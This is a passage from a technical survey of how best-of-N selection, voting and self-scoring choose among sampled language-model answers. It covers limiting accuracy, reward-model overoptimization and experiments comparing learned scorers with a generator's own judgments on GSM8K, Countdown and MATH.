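As N grows, both powers of 1 − s vanish and accuracy tends to

$$\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}$$

Iyengar proves a version without the second term, in which the system returns no answer when no candidate passes, and extends it to pools that mix several generators. The proof assumes that candidates for the same problem are independent. The table uses t = 0.9 and f = 0.1.

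| Samples | Coverage, p = 0.2 | Accuracy, p = 0.2 | Coverage, p = 0.02 | Accuracy, p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 16 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| limit | 1 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.16 |

On the easier problem, accuracy stops rising after about 16 samples, and the selection gap stays at 31 points with further sampling. On the harder problem, extra samples keep adding correct candidates, but wrong candidates that pass accumulate faster. Out of every 1,000 samples, about 18 are correct and pass, while 98 are wrong and pass.

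The limit is easier to understand as odds. The odds that a single sample is correct are p to 1 − p, and selection multiplies them by t/f, which is 9 here. Odds of 1 to 4 on the easier problem become 9 to 4, and odds of 1 to 49 on the harder one become 9 to 49. Once t is high, nearly all further improvement has to come from lowering f. On the easier problem, raising t from 0.9 to 1 lifts the limit only from 0.69 to 0.71, while halving f lifts it to 0.82. Reaching 90% accuracy with t = 0.9 would require the scorer to pass no more than 2.5% of wrong candidates on the easier problem and 0.2% on the harder one.

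*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tests the formula directly on 512 GSM8K questions with 32 samples each, using a scorer given the right answers but with some of its verdicts flipped. Single samples were right 20.9% of the time (p = 0.209). With 10% of verdicts flipped, the formula gives a limit of 70%, but best-of-32 reached 53.1%. With 30% flipped, the prediction is 38% and the result was 28.7%. With half flipped, both are 21%. The first two predictions are too high because they use the average p. Coverage was only 77.2%, so nearly a quarter of the questions had no correct sample to select.

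Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, used the same limit to compare weak and strong generators that write programs until one passes a set of unit tests. They assumed that the tests never reject a correct program but sometimes pass a wrong one. As a weak generator resamples, its accuracy then approaches the share of its passing programs that are correct. If a strong generator is more accurate than that on its first attempt, the weak one can never catch up by resampling. On HumanEval+, a set of Python problems with extra hidden tests, GPT-4o's first-attempt accuracy was above this limit for several weak models.

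Weak models' passing programs were wrong more often because weak models made more mistakes, even though their mistakes were easier to detect. On HumanEval+, Iyengar found that the ordinary tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and the false-positive rate is 1.5%, then 88% of its passing programs are correct. For a strong model that is right 90% of the time, the figure is 97% even with a false-positive rate of 31%. The false-positive rate depends on both the scorer and the generator, so anyone who changes the generator has to measure it again.

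Stroebl and colleagues also found that the best number of attempts is often below ten, even when they ignore the computation used. This result requires the further assumption that a wrong answer does harm and giving no answer does not. Their model divides tasks into easy and hard. For Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and 42% are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests pass a quarter of wrong programs. Each failed attempt makes it more likely that the task is hard, and on hard tasks most passing programs are wrong. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the first attempt adds 0.449 to the expected reward and the second adds 0.023, but the third subtracts 0.011. Mathematics benchmarks give zero for both a wrong answer and no answer, so accuracy never falls with N for a pass/fail scorer, provided that t is larger than f.

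### Graded scores and the upper tail

Most learned scorers give a number instead of a verdict. A larger pool usually has a higher top score, so what matters for best-of-N is how many candidates are correct among those with very high scores. Let H(y) be the share of all samples that score below y. A correct candidate with score Y wins if the other N − 1 all score lower, which has probability H(Y)ᴺ⁻¹. Any of the N samples could be that candidate, so accuracy is

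$$A_N=N\,p\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[H(Y)^{N-1}\bigr]$$

where the average is over the scores of correct candidates. Iyengar proves that this converges to the share of correct candidates at the very top of the score range, when that share settles to a limit.

Suppose p = 0.2 and scores are normally distributed, with mean 1 for correct candidates and mean 0 for wrong ones. If both distributions have a standard deviation of 1, a correct candidate is exp(y − ½) times as likely as a wrong one to score y. This ratio grows without bound as y increases, so accuracy tends to 1 as the number of samples grows. If wrong scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 instead, the ratio tends to 0, and so does accuracy.

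| Score | Share of samples above it (equal spread) | Chance correct, equal spread | Chance correct, wrong scores spread 20% wider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 20 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 1 in 178 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 1 in 3,386 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 1 in 152,000 | 0.96 | 0.37 |

The within-problem AUROC is 0.76 in the first case and 0.74 in the second. Two scorers can therefore rank ordinary pairs almost equally well and still have opposite limits. Even in the favorable case, each further point of score requires a pool many times larger.

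A few extreme scoring errors are enough to reverse the rise in accuracy. If one wrong candidate in 1,000 outscores every correct one, and the scores otherwise have equal spread as before, these candidates make up 0.8 × 0.001, or 0.08%, of all samples. Best-of-N can be right only if a pool of N samples contains none of them, and the probability of that, (1 − 0.0008)ᴺ, falls toward zero as N grows.

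| Samples | Accuracy without the extreme errors | Pools that contain none of them | Accuracy with the extreme errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 99.9% | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 99% | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.74 | 92% | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.86 | 45% | 0.39 |
| 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.03% | 0.00 |

Accuracy peaks at about 100 samples and then falls sharply. The extreme errors lower the AUROC only from 0.760 to 0.759, so a test on a few hundred candidates could easily miss them.

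### Over-optimizing a learned score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured a rise and fall of this kind. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true quality of each answer. They trained smaller scorers, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, then selected answers with the small scorers and graded those answers with the large model.

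They measured selection pressure by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the answers that best-of-N returns and single samples, which is

$$D=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

With d = √D, the average true score, relative to that of a single sample, followed

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where α and β depend on the scorer. The gain is largest at d = α/2β. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 samples, and then tested it with 60,000. Larger scorers had a smaller β, so their results declined less. A larger generator gained less from selection, but its peak came at almost the same divergence.

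This decline is much gentler than the one in the table above because d grows slowly, from 1.9 for 100 samples to 2.4 for 1,000 and 3.2 for 60,000. If the gain peaks at 1,000 samples, the formula predicts that 91% of it remains at 60,000, and that it takes about 50 billion samples to lose all of it. But the formula describes an average quality score over many prompts, which doesn't translate directly into the share of correct answers on a mathematics benchmark. That share can fall quickly if a scorer makes a few extreme errors.

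Gao and colleagues also considered what kind of scorer error could make true quality fall as selection increases. If the score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, expected true quality rises linearly with the score. Selection still favors answers with lucky noise, so true quality improves less than the scores do, but more selection never lowers expected true quality. Since true quality did fall in their experiments, either the noise must have had some other distribution or the scorer must have gone wrong on unusual answers. They thought the second explanation was the main one. For instance, a scorer might learn from typical answers that longer is better, and then give high scores to answers whose extra length adds nothing.

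The number of training comparisons also limits the gain, though Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simplified model. In the model, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction q of the responses relevant. The training data consist of M comparisons between pairs, picked without knowledge of their quality. Any method of selection whose divergence from the generator is at most K then has an average gain of no more than

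$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2qM)\}}$$

For best-of-N, K is the divergence D given above, which is roughly log N. Once log N is well above log(1 + 2qM), more samples stop raising this ceiling and only more training data can. More data also raises it slowly, since doubling the ceiling requires 1 + 2qM to grow from, say, a thousand to a trillion.

The independence assumption is severe because it means that comparisons provide no information about responses outside the training data, while a real scorer is useful only because it generalizes to new text. Even so, the predicted shape fits well. Aouad and colleagues trained scorers with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and the formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the gain. The theorem gives an upper bound that levels off, so it does not itself predict a fall.

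### Is best-of-N the best rule?

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved results that assume no particular shape for the scores. Their bounds depend on ε², the scorer's mean squared error over the generator's samples, and on how well the generator covers good answers. They measure coverage by comparing the generator with a better one. For problems with right and wrong answers, a natural comparison is an ideal generator that writes only the correct candidates, in their original proportions. It makes each of them 1/p times as likely. Up to constant factors, one of their theorems then says that the chance of a wrong answer is at most

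$$e^{-Np}+\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

once N is at least 1/p. The first term is close to (1 − p)ᴺ, the chance that the pool has no correct candidate, and it shrinks as N grows.

The second term grows with N. Best-of-N can return a particular text only if the generator sampled it, and N samples are at most N times as likely to include that text as one sample is. The mean squared error on the chosen candidate is therefore at most N times that on a single sample, so the average error is at most √N times the root mean squared error on a single sample.

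The theorem's bound is cautious, as a nearly perfect scorer shows. Suppose the scorer rates 0.08% of samples as certain successes when they are failures, and makes almost no other errors, so ε² is 0.0008. With 100 samples, the second term is 0.28, but the pool contains one of these misjudged samples only 8% of the time. The theorem is more useful for choosing N, the number of samples. Its suggested N is of the order of (1/p) log(1/ε), which is 18 for p = 0.2. In this example, 18 samples give 96.8% accuracy, compared with 97.7% at the true optimum of about 25.

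Huang and colleagues also constructed cases in which the loss grows in proportion to √N, so no bound that holds for every scorer can be much better. These are worst cases, and the example above of normal scores with equal spread shows that choices made by a scorer with errors can also keep improving however large N gets. Mean squared error, ε², is also an imperfect measure of a scorer, because adding 2 to every score makes it much larger without changing any choice.

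So best-of-N is close to optimal under this measure when N is well chosen and the generator gives reasonable probability to every answer that an ideal generator would write. If the generator does this only on average, best-of-N's worst-case loss shrinks as ε^(2/3), while the best possible rule's shrinks as ε. Huang and colleagues give a rule that achieves this faster rate. It draws N candidates and uses their scores to set a cutoff. It then draws new candidates, accepts each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff, and returns the first one accepted.

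Best-of-N can return a rare candidate up to N times as often as a single sample would. The new rule caps that factor at a level set by a parameter β, so its guarantee does not get worse as N grows. With a cap of 10, if wrong candidates make up 0.08% of samples, the rule would return one at most about 0.8% of the time. β is hard to choose because its best value depends on ε and on the generator's coverage, and neither is usually known.

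### Where voting ends up

As N grows, each answer's share of the votes in majority voting approaches the probability that the generator gives that answer. The vote therefore converges on the generator's most common answer. On a single problem, its accuracy tends to 1 if that answer is correct and to 0 if it is wrong. Accuracy can approach a value in between only if two or more answers tie exactly for most common.

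If p = 0.2 and the wrong samples are scattered over many answers, each with a probability below 0.2, the vote is eventually always right. If one wrong answer has a probability of 0.3, the vote is eventually always wrong. The pass/fail scorer with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 is right 69% of the time in both cases, because best-of-N does not use agreement between candidates. When the correct answer is only the second most likely, a vote over a few samples sometimes still picks it, so accuracy on such problems falls as more samples are added.

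The approach to the limit can be slow when the two leading answers have similar probabilities. If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.2, about 18 samples are enough for the first answer to beat the second in 95% of pools. If they are 0.35 and 0.30, about 700 samples are needed.

In weighted voting, let q be an answer's probability and m the average score of the candidates that reach it. After N samples, the answer's total score is close to N × q × m, so the vote converges on the answer with the largest product qm. A correct answer with half the probability of its strongest rival needs more than twice the rival's average score to win.

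This average is why weighted voting can have a much higher limit than best-of-N with the same scorer. Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.2, one wrong answer has 0.4, and the pass/fail scorer makes its errors independently. The correct answer's product is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and the wrong one's is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. With enough samples, weighted voting is always right, majority voting is always wrong, and best-of-N is right 69% of the time. But if the scorer passes half of the candidates with that wrong answer, the wrong answer's product rises to 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, and weighted voting converges on it instead.

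### Where self-scoring ends up

Ranking by total log-probability selects the most probable text in the pool. In the limit it returns the most probable text that the generator can produce, and Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, worked out how many samples that takes. If the most probable text has probability π, the generator misses it N times in a row with probability (1 − π)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−Nπ). To find it with probability at least 1 − ρ, it is enough to draw

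$$N\ge\frac{\log(1/\rho)}{\pi}$$

samples. The theorem also covers texts that are nearly as probable as the best one, and then π is their combined probability.

A 200-token solution in which each token has probability 0.98 has a total probability of 0.0176. If that is the most probable text, a set of about 170 samples will include it 95% of the time. If the most probable text has 2,000 such tokens, its probability is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸, and no feasible number of samples is likely to include it. For long reasoning, therefore, how the score ranks the sampled candidates is what matters, and the limit as the number of samples grows is mostly of theoretical interest.

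Huang and colleagues use *sharpening* to mean any process that shifts a model toward the outputs the model itself scores highest. Their theorems cover how to find the highest-scoring output, or train a model to produce it, and assume that this output is worth having. The evidence for that assumption is mixed. With 50 samples, choosing the most probable one was more accurate than taking a single random sample for every model and task they tried. But accuracy usually stopped rising after 10 or 20 samples and sometimes fell. In some cases the model was too weak at the task for its probabilities to be informative. In others, such as GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, the most probable responses were short ones that left out the reasoning. The total also favored the shorter, wrong solution to the baker's problem.

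Majority voting also fits this framework. Its score for a candidate is the total probability of all texts with the same final answer, whereas log-probability scores each text separately. Suppose the generator can reach the correct answer through 1,000 texts, each with probability 0.0003, and one wrong solution has probability 0.002. The correct answer has a total probability of 0.3, so it wins the vote if no other answer has more, but log-probability ranks the wrong solution above each of the correct texts.

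As the number of samples grows, selecting by mean log-probability leads toward the text that is most predictable per token, and selecting by P(True) leads toward the text to which the generator gives the highest probability of being true. Any deterministic scorer, including a learned one, eventually leads best-of-N to a single text if one text scores highest. Accuracy on each problem would then end at 0 or 1, depending on whether that text is correct. The smooth curves of the normal model describe the long stretch before that, when the pool still holds only a tiny part of what the generator could write.

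### Consequences for the scorer advantage

The scorer advantage is zero with one sample, because there is nothing to choose between. As the number of samples grows, it approaches the learned scorer's limiting accuracy minus self-scoring's, and these two limits are largely unrelated. For example, on a benchmark where every problem has p = 0.2, the pass/fail scorer's limit is 69%. If the generator's most probable text is correct on 40% of the problems, the advantage tends to 29 points. If it is correct on 80%, the advantage tends to −11. At intermediate values of N, the advantage can widen while self-scoring has leveled off and the learned scorer is still improving, then shrink if larger pools include samples on which the learned scorer makes extreme errors. The advantage at one value of N is therefore a poor predictor of the advantage at another.

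The results so far favor a scorer whose errors are independent of the generator's. Suppose instead that a third of the wrong candidates contain a mistake that the scorer never detects, while it still passes only 10% of the other wrong candidates. Its overall false-positive rate rises from 0.1 to 0.4, and with p = 0.2 and t = 0.9 the limit of best-of-N falls from 0.69 to 0.36. Repeating the check many times and taking the majority result removes only the random errors. The scorer then passes all the correct candidates and exactly a third of the wrong ones, so the limit rises to 0.43, whereas it would rise to 1 without the shared mistakes.

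Self-scoring is especially prone to this problem. The generator assigns high probability to its common mistakes, so scoring by log-probability tends to favor them. If the generator is prompted to grade its own solutions, the same flaw that produced a mistake can also lead it to grade that mistake as correct. Training a separate scorer on labeled solutions can correct some of these errors, but the scorer's errors may still be correlated with the generator's.

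Iyengar measured how much the errors of eight language-model judges overlapped when they checked MATH-500 solutions by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Replacing one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote over nine such calls raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, and of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. The ratio of these rates, t/f, fell slightly, from 1.84 to 1.79, and accuracy hardly changed. On graduate-level science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, and nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and added 4.8 points of accuracy with 64 samples.

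## Experiments that score the same samples both ways

Theory doesn't settle whether a learned scorer or self-scoring chooses better, so researchers have to measure it. The cleanest test gives both methods the same candidates. Coverage is then equal, so any difference in accuracy comes from how the methods choose.

### A scorer made from the generator

Korman ran this test with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, as the generator. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, first raised its accuracy on Countdown and GSM8K until further training stopped helping. For each task, Korman then fine-tuned a copy of the generator as the scorer, so the scorer is the same size as the generator and started from its weights.

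The scorer works backward. The generator reads a problem, writes its reasoning and then gives an answer. The scorer reads the problem and the answer together, and then computes how likely the reasoning is. If the reasoning has n tokens, c₁ to cₙ, followed by an end marker cₙ₊₁, the score is

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1}\log q(c_i\mid P,A,c_1,\dots,c_{i-1})$$

where P is the problem, A is the candidate's own answer and q is the scorer's probability. The score takes a single pass and needs no reference answer.

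Korman first tried training the copy only to predict the reasoning of correct candidates. The result tended to ignore the answer, probably because the reasoning has far more tokens than the answer does. So Korman added a contrastive term, which penalizes the scorer unless it finds correct reasoning clearly more likely than incorrect reasoning. This required sampling 32 candidates for each training problem and keeping the problems that had both kinds. Write ℓ₊ for the average log-probability per token that the scorer gives to the reasoning of the correct candidates, and ℓ₋ for the same average over the incorrect ones. The extra loss is

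$$\max\bigl(1-(\ell_+-\ell_-),\,0\bigr)$$

If ℓ₊ is −0.3 and ℓ₋ is −0.7, the difference is 0.4 and the loss is 0.6. The loss reaches zero when the difference is 1, so that the geometric mean probability of tokens in correct reasoning is about 2.7 times that of tokens in incorrect reasoning. As with a ranking loss over pairs, the scorer can't lower this loss by learning which problems are hard. But the loss depends only on averages, so one incorrect candidate can still outscore all the correct ones.

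The table gives the accuracy of each method on mixed problems, with 32 candidates per problem.

| Selection method | Countdown | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Learned scorer | 96.9% | 76.5% |
| Majority voting | 75.3% | 75.4% |
| Generator's log-probability | 75.7% | 63.1% |
| Shortest reasoning | 86.9% | 69.9% |
| Random choice | 56.1% | 63.8% |

The learned scorer beat self-scoring by a wide margin on both tasks, and on GSM8K, choosing by the generator's log-probability was no better than choosing at random. The scorer clearly beat majority voting only on Countdown.

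On Countdown, choosing the candidate with the shortest reasoning was 11 points more accurate than choosing by log-probability, and neither method needs training. Failed attempts tend to run long because the generator keeps trying new combinations of the numbers. A learned scorer could pick up the same pattern, but its further 10-point lead over choosing the shortest reasoning must come from something else.

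On GSM8K, the scorer and the vote nearly tied but differed greatly in which problems they got right. Korman split the mixed problems by whether the correct candidates were a minority or a majority of the 32.

| Problems | Number | Learned scorer | Majority voting | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, correct minority | 1,387 | 92.9% | 38.8% | 19.6% |
| Countdown, correct majority | 2,096 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 81.6% |
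| GSM8K, correct minority | 141 | 38.3% | 19.3% | 21.7% |
| GSM8K, correct majority | 331 | 92.7% | 99.7% | 84.8% |

On GSM8K, the scorer solved about 27 more problems than voting when a minority of the candidates were correct, and about 23 fewer when a majority were. Voting did better on Countdown than on GSM8K when correct candidates were a minority, because a correct answer can win with few votes if the wrong answers are scattered.

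Countdown is easier to score because its answer is a full expression. To make 24 from 2, 3, 5 and 9, a candidate might answer (9 − 5) × 2 × 3, which contains the whole solution. The answer to a GSM8K problem is a single number, such as the 28 rolls in the baker's problem. It shows little about how the candidate reached it, so the scorer has to check the reasoning for mistakes.

Korman gives this explanation for a different use of the same model, writing out reasoning that leads to a known answer, but it probably holds for scoring too. On Countdown problems that the generator solved at most a quarter of the time, reasoning written this way raised the generator's rate of correct first tries from 9% to 45%. On similarly hard GSM8K problems, the rate rose only from 7% to 15%.

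Differences in training may also have contributed. Korman had 40,000 training problems for Countdown and about 7,500 for GSM8K. For GSM8K, Korman used the scorer saved at step 25,000 because progress on Countdown had leveled off at about that point. At 32 problems per step, 25,000 steps is about 20 passes through the Countdown problems and more than 100 through the GSM8K problems, so the GSM8K scorer had more opportunity to overfit.

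A short program can check Countdown answers exactly, so the Countdown result matters mainly as evidence that training can turn a poor judge into a very good one when the answer reveals the solution. The GSM8K result is a better guide to word problems.

The scorer differs from the generator's log-probability in its training and in seeing the answer before the reasoning, and the experiment doesn't show how much each difference contributes. Log-probability is only one form of self-scoring, and a generator prompted to judge its own candidates might have done better.

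### The same judge before and after training

Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Reasoning*, tested Qwen3-8B as a judge of its own solutions, before and after training it for the task. The judge reads a problem with two candidates, writes out an analysis of both, and rates each from 0 to 10. Training used reinforcement learning with a reward based on cross-entropy. A rating v becomes a probability

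$$\hat p = 0.1 + 0.08\,v$$

and the reward is log p̂ if the candidate is correct and log(1 − p̂) if it is incorrect.

| Rating | Reward if correct | Reward if incorrect | Average if half are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −1.20 |
| 5 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0 | −2.30 | −0.11 | −1.20 |

A judge that rates every candidate 10 would do better to rate every candidate 5, and would do best to rate correct candidates high and incorrect ones low.

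Before training, Qwen3-8B gave most candidates a 10, and about half the candidates at each rating were correct. After training, it used more of the scale, and candidates with higher ratings were more often correct. The gap between its ratings of correct and incorrect solutions to AIME problems also grew much larger.

The model's ability to solve problems hardly changed. Its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 77% to 78% on the 2024 AIME and from 66% to 68% on the 2025 AIME, so the ratings improved because training taught the model to judge solutions. The mathematics training data was small, with 3,634 pairs of solutions to 628 problems. A second stage added programming problems.

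Garg and colleagues also measured final accuracy, but without a fixed pool of candidates. Their system sampled two candidates and drew more only if the judge rated both as incorrect, up to a set limit. It beat majority voting when the limit was low and roughly matched it when the limit was high. Because the ratings also determined how many candidates the system drew, these figures don't isolate how well the judge chose among them.

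Rating candidates individually has a clear advantage over counting votes because the judge can reject all the candidates. When Qwen3-8B failed a problem on all 16 attempts, it often repeated the same wrong answer. Under voting, that agreement counts as evidence that the answer is right.

*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) earlier compared trained scorers with a prompted judge on the same candidates. The models are now old, but the design is closer to a direct test. One trained scorer answered the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and its score was the probability of "Yes". Another wrote 32 checks of each candidate, and its score was the average probability of "Yes" across them. The judge was the generator itself, without extra training. It also wrote 32 checks of each candidate, and the majority verdict decided whether the candidate counted as correct.

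In two text-manipulation tasks, joining the last letters of a list of words and sorting words, the small model Gemma-2B was the generator, the judge and the starting point for the trained scorers. Single attempts succeeded 5% of the time on average. Best-of-N with a scorer trained to write out its verification succeeded 45.3% of the time, close to what a perfect scorer would have achieved and well above the result with the prompted judge. The test lists were longer than any in training, so the scorers had not simply memorized answers.

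On GSM8K, Gemini 1.0 Pro both generated and judged the samples. It solved 73% of the problems in one attempt, while best-of-N with a trained scorer based on Gemma 2 9B reached 93.4%. Trained scorers with two and seven billion parameters also beat the judge, even though Gemini 1.0 Pro was the more capable model, so training mattered more than size in this comparison. The judge may have done worse partly because its majority verdict has only two values, which leaves many candidates tied.

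Gemini 1.0 Pro, rather than a stronger model, wrote the checks used to train the GSM8K scorers. It was given a reference solution with the right final answer, which made mistakes easier to find. Zhang and colleagues kept only the checks whose verdicts matched the known labels. The scorers learned to write such checks without a reference solution, so their advantage over the judge came from the right answers used to prepare their training data.

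A plain scorer, which outputs a number without writing anything, produced most of the gain. The next table gives results on mathematics exams from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice tests. All the scorers had trained only on grade-school problems.

| Exam | Single attempt | Plain learned scorer | Trained written verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
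| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

Written verification helped more on the two harder exams. It also caught some mistakes that are easy to miss in a quick reading. In one grade-school problem, two streaming services cost $10 each, but the candidate solution used $10 as the total for both. The plain scorer gave this solution 0.999, while the written checks gave it an average of 0.0015.

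### Which self-score ranks best

Cheng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *Score × Decoder*, compared four self-scores on the same 100 candidates for each MATH-500 problem. The generator was Qwen3-1.7B, in both its pretrained version and its chat version, which has further training to follow instructions. The scores were:

- the mean log-probability of the candidate's tokens;
- the candidate's total probability, raised to the fourth power;
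- a contrastive score, which measures how much more probable the candidate becomes when a long analysis of the problem comes before it;
- a one-token verdict, in which the model judges the candidate and the score compares the probabilities of a check mark and a cross.

The verdict, a variant of P(True), had the best within-problem AUROC for both versions of the model. Mean log-probability ranked candidates only weakly for the pretrained version and was close to useless for the chat version. The contrastive score was the weakest overall. Total probability did fairly well for the chat version and poorly for the pretrained one. Cheng and colleagues attribute the chat result to that version's already concentrated output, not to an ability to distinguish correct candidates from incorrect ones.

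Raising the total probability to the fourth power doesn't change the ranking, but it has a large effect on a weighted vote. If one candidate's total log-probability is 5 higher than another's, its weight is e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as large. A single candidate then decides the vote, so the result is the same as best-of-N. When Cheng and colleagues weighted votes this way, accuracy collapsed for the pretrained version. The verdict gave the most reliable weights.

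They also tried putting filler text in the prompt before the verdict, such as a count from 50 down to 1. This gives the model more tokens to process without making it write more. The accuracy of the top-ranked candidate varied with the filler by about nine points for the pretrained version, where the count did best, and by about three for the chat version. Within-problem AUROC and weighted-vote accuracy hardly changed. A prompt can therefore improve best-of-N, which uses only the top-ranked candidate, even if it ranks the rest no better.

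The experiment had no learned scorer, so it only compares self-scores with one another. But it suggests that Korman's comparison tested the learned scorer against a weak self-score, log-probability. On a model nearly three times as large, the generator's own judgment was a better self-score than log-probability.

The value of a self-judgment also depends on the kind of question. Phalod tested this by letting models decline to answer when their confidence was low. On difficult science questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could answer 46% with an error rate of 10% when P(True) decided which to answer, compared with 33% for total log-probability and less than 1% for mean log-probability. On questions about popular misconceptions, total log-probability did better than P(True). Even with an error rate of 20%, the model could answer less than 1% of these questions using P(True), compared with 35% using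 total log-probability.

Phalod suggests that a model may be able to detect shaky reasoning but not false information it has learned. The two sets of questions differ in other ways too, so this is only one possible explanation. The comparison with total log-probability is also inexact, because P(True) scored the answers with the highest mean log-probability, while total log-probability was used to select its own answers, which were sometimes different. As in Phalod's other tests, the confidence scores ranked answers to different questions, not several candidates for one question.

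### The effect of size

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how self-judgment changes with model size. They took pretrained models from seven families and sampled 128 solutions per problem. Each model checked each of its own solutions once. The researchers then discarded the low-scoring solutions and compared the accuracy of the rest with that of the full set. This measures how well a model filters its solutions, which is less demanding than choosing a single one.

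On GSM8K and MATH, the smallest models, including Qwen-2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B, gained nothing from almost any kind of check, although both of these models could solve some of the problems. In one exception, from a comparison of ways to combine checks, a one-token verdict with a well-chosen cutoff raised Qwen-2-0.5B's accuracy by 3.4 points, while its written checks added less than one point. Medium-sized models always gained from written checks, but not always from the one-token verdict.

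Larger models usually have less room to improve, so Song and colleagues also divided each gain by the largest gain possible. If filtering raises accuracy on a problem from 60% to 68%, it gains 8 of a possible 40 points, a relative gain of 20%. When models wrote out a check and then gave a grade from 1 to 10, the relative gain rose steadily with the computation used in pretraining, but the gain in percentage points showed no such trend. Models of every size gave 10 more often than any other grade, as Qwen3-8B did before Garg and colleagues trained it.

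The difference was most striking on four-by-four sudoku puzzles. Only the largest models benefited from checking their own grids, even though checking a finished grid seems much easier than filling one in. Filtering left Qwen-2-7B's accuracy at 2.1% but raised Qwen-2-72B's from 8.8% to 25.8%. Song and colleagues suggest that smaller models have seen plenty of checked mathematics in their training data but few checked sudoku grids. On factual questions, filtering added less than a percentage point at any model size, since a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either.

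Phalod's results also show that a model can get better at judging answers without its token probabilities becoming more informative. On the science questions, the AUROC of P(True) rose from 0.765 for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to 0.886 for the 7B version, while that of mean log-probability barely changed, from 0.557 to 0.555. But size is not enough by itself, since P(True) failed for a DeepSeek model of similar size.

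A larger model can also improve selection without being trained as a scorer. In *The Larger the Better?*, Hassid, Remez and colleagues (2024) had Code Llama 7B write 2,000 programs for each of 664 Python tasks. They ranked the programs by mean log-probability under Code Llama models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. Selecting programs by the 7B model's own ranking beat using its single zero-temperature answer, and the larger models ranked the programs better.

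They also added a learned scorer to these rankings, and it didn't help. Its designers had built it to use the results of running each program, but Hassid and colleagues withheld those results because they were studying cases where no tests are available. Without them, the scorer's training on labels was of little use.

Song and colleagues paired different models from the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families to measure the effects of generator size and judge size separately. The gain grew with the size of the judge and shrank with the size of the generator, because a larger generator's mistakes were harder to detect. Both effects put a small scorer attached to a very large generator at a disadvantage. Training can offset some of this, and Garg and colleagues report that their trained 8B judge also worked on solutions from Qwen3-32B.

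None of these studies compares a learned scorer with self-scoring on a frontier model. The generators in the 2026 studies had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Self-judgment tends to improve with model size, so the large advantage Korman measured for a learned scorer on a 0.6-billion-parameter generator could shrink greatly or reverse on a frontier model.

### The effect of independence

Korman's scorer and the trained Qwen3-8B judge both began as copies of the generator, so these learned scorers are not independent of it. On the GSM8K problems where most of the generator's answers were wrong, Korman's scorer chose correctly 38.3% of the time, compared with 21.7% for a random choice. So training had corrected some of the errors that the copy might have shared with the generator. The experiment doesn't show whether an unrelated scorer would have done better.

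In *Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2024; a different team from the one behind *Generative Verifiers*) used verdicts on a small model's solutions to decide which ones it should revise. They fine-tuned copies of Gemma-7B and LLaMA-2-13B to judge whether solutions were correct, and compared them with GPT-4 prompted with a few examples. The table shows Gemma-7B's accuracy on GSM8K.

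| Source of the verdicts | Who revised the solution | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | nobody | 36.3% |
| Gemma-7B with a prompt | Gemma-7B with a prompt | 36.3% |
| Fine-tuned copy of Gemma-7B | fine-tuned reviser | 36.7% |
| GPT-4 with a prompt | fine-tuned reviser | 42.5% |
| The correct answers | fine-tuned reviser | 47.4% |

The same model made the revisions in the last three rows, so the differences between those rows come from the verdicts. The fine-tuned copy's verdicts added almost nothing to accuracy. On a set of easy MATH problems, which were not in the copy's training data, its verdicts added nothing, while GPT-4's raised accuracy from 27.1% to 39.2%.

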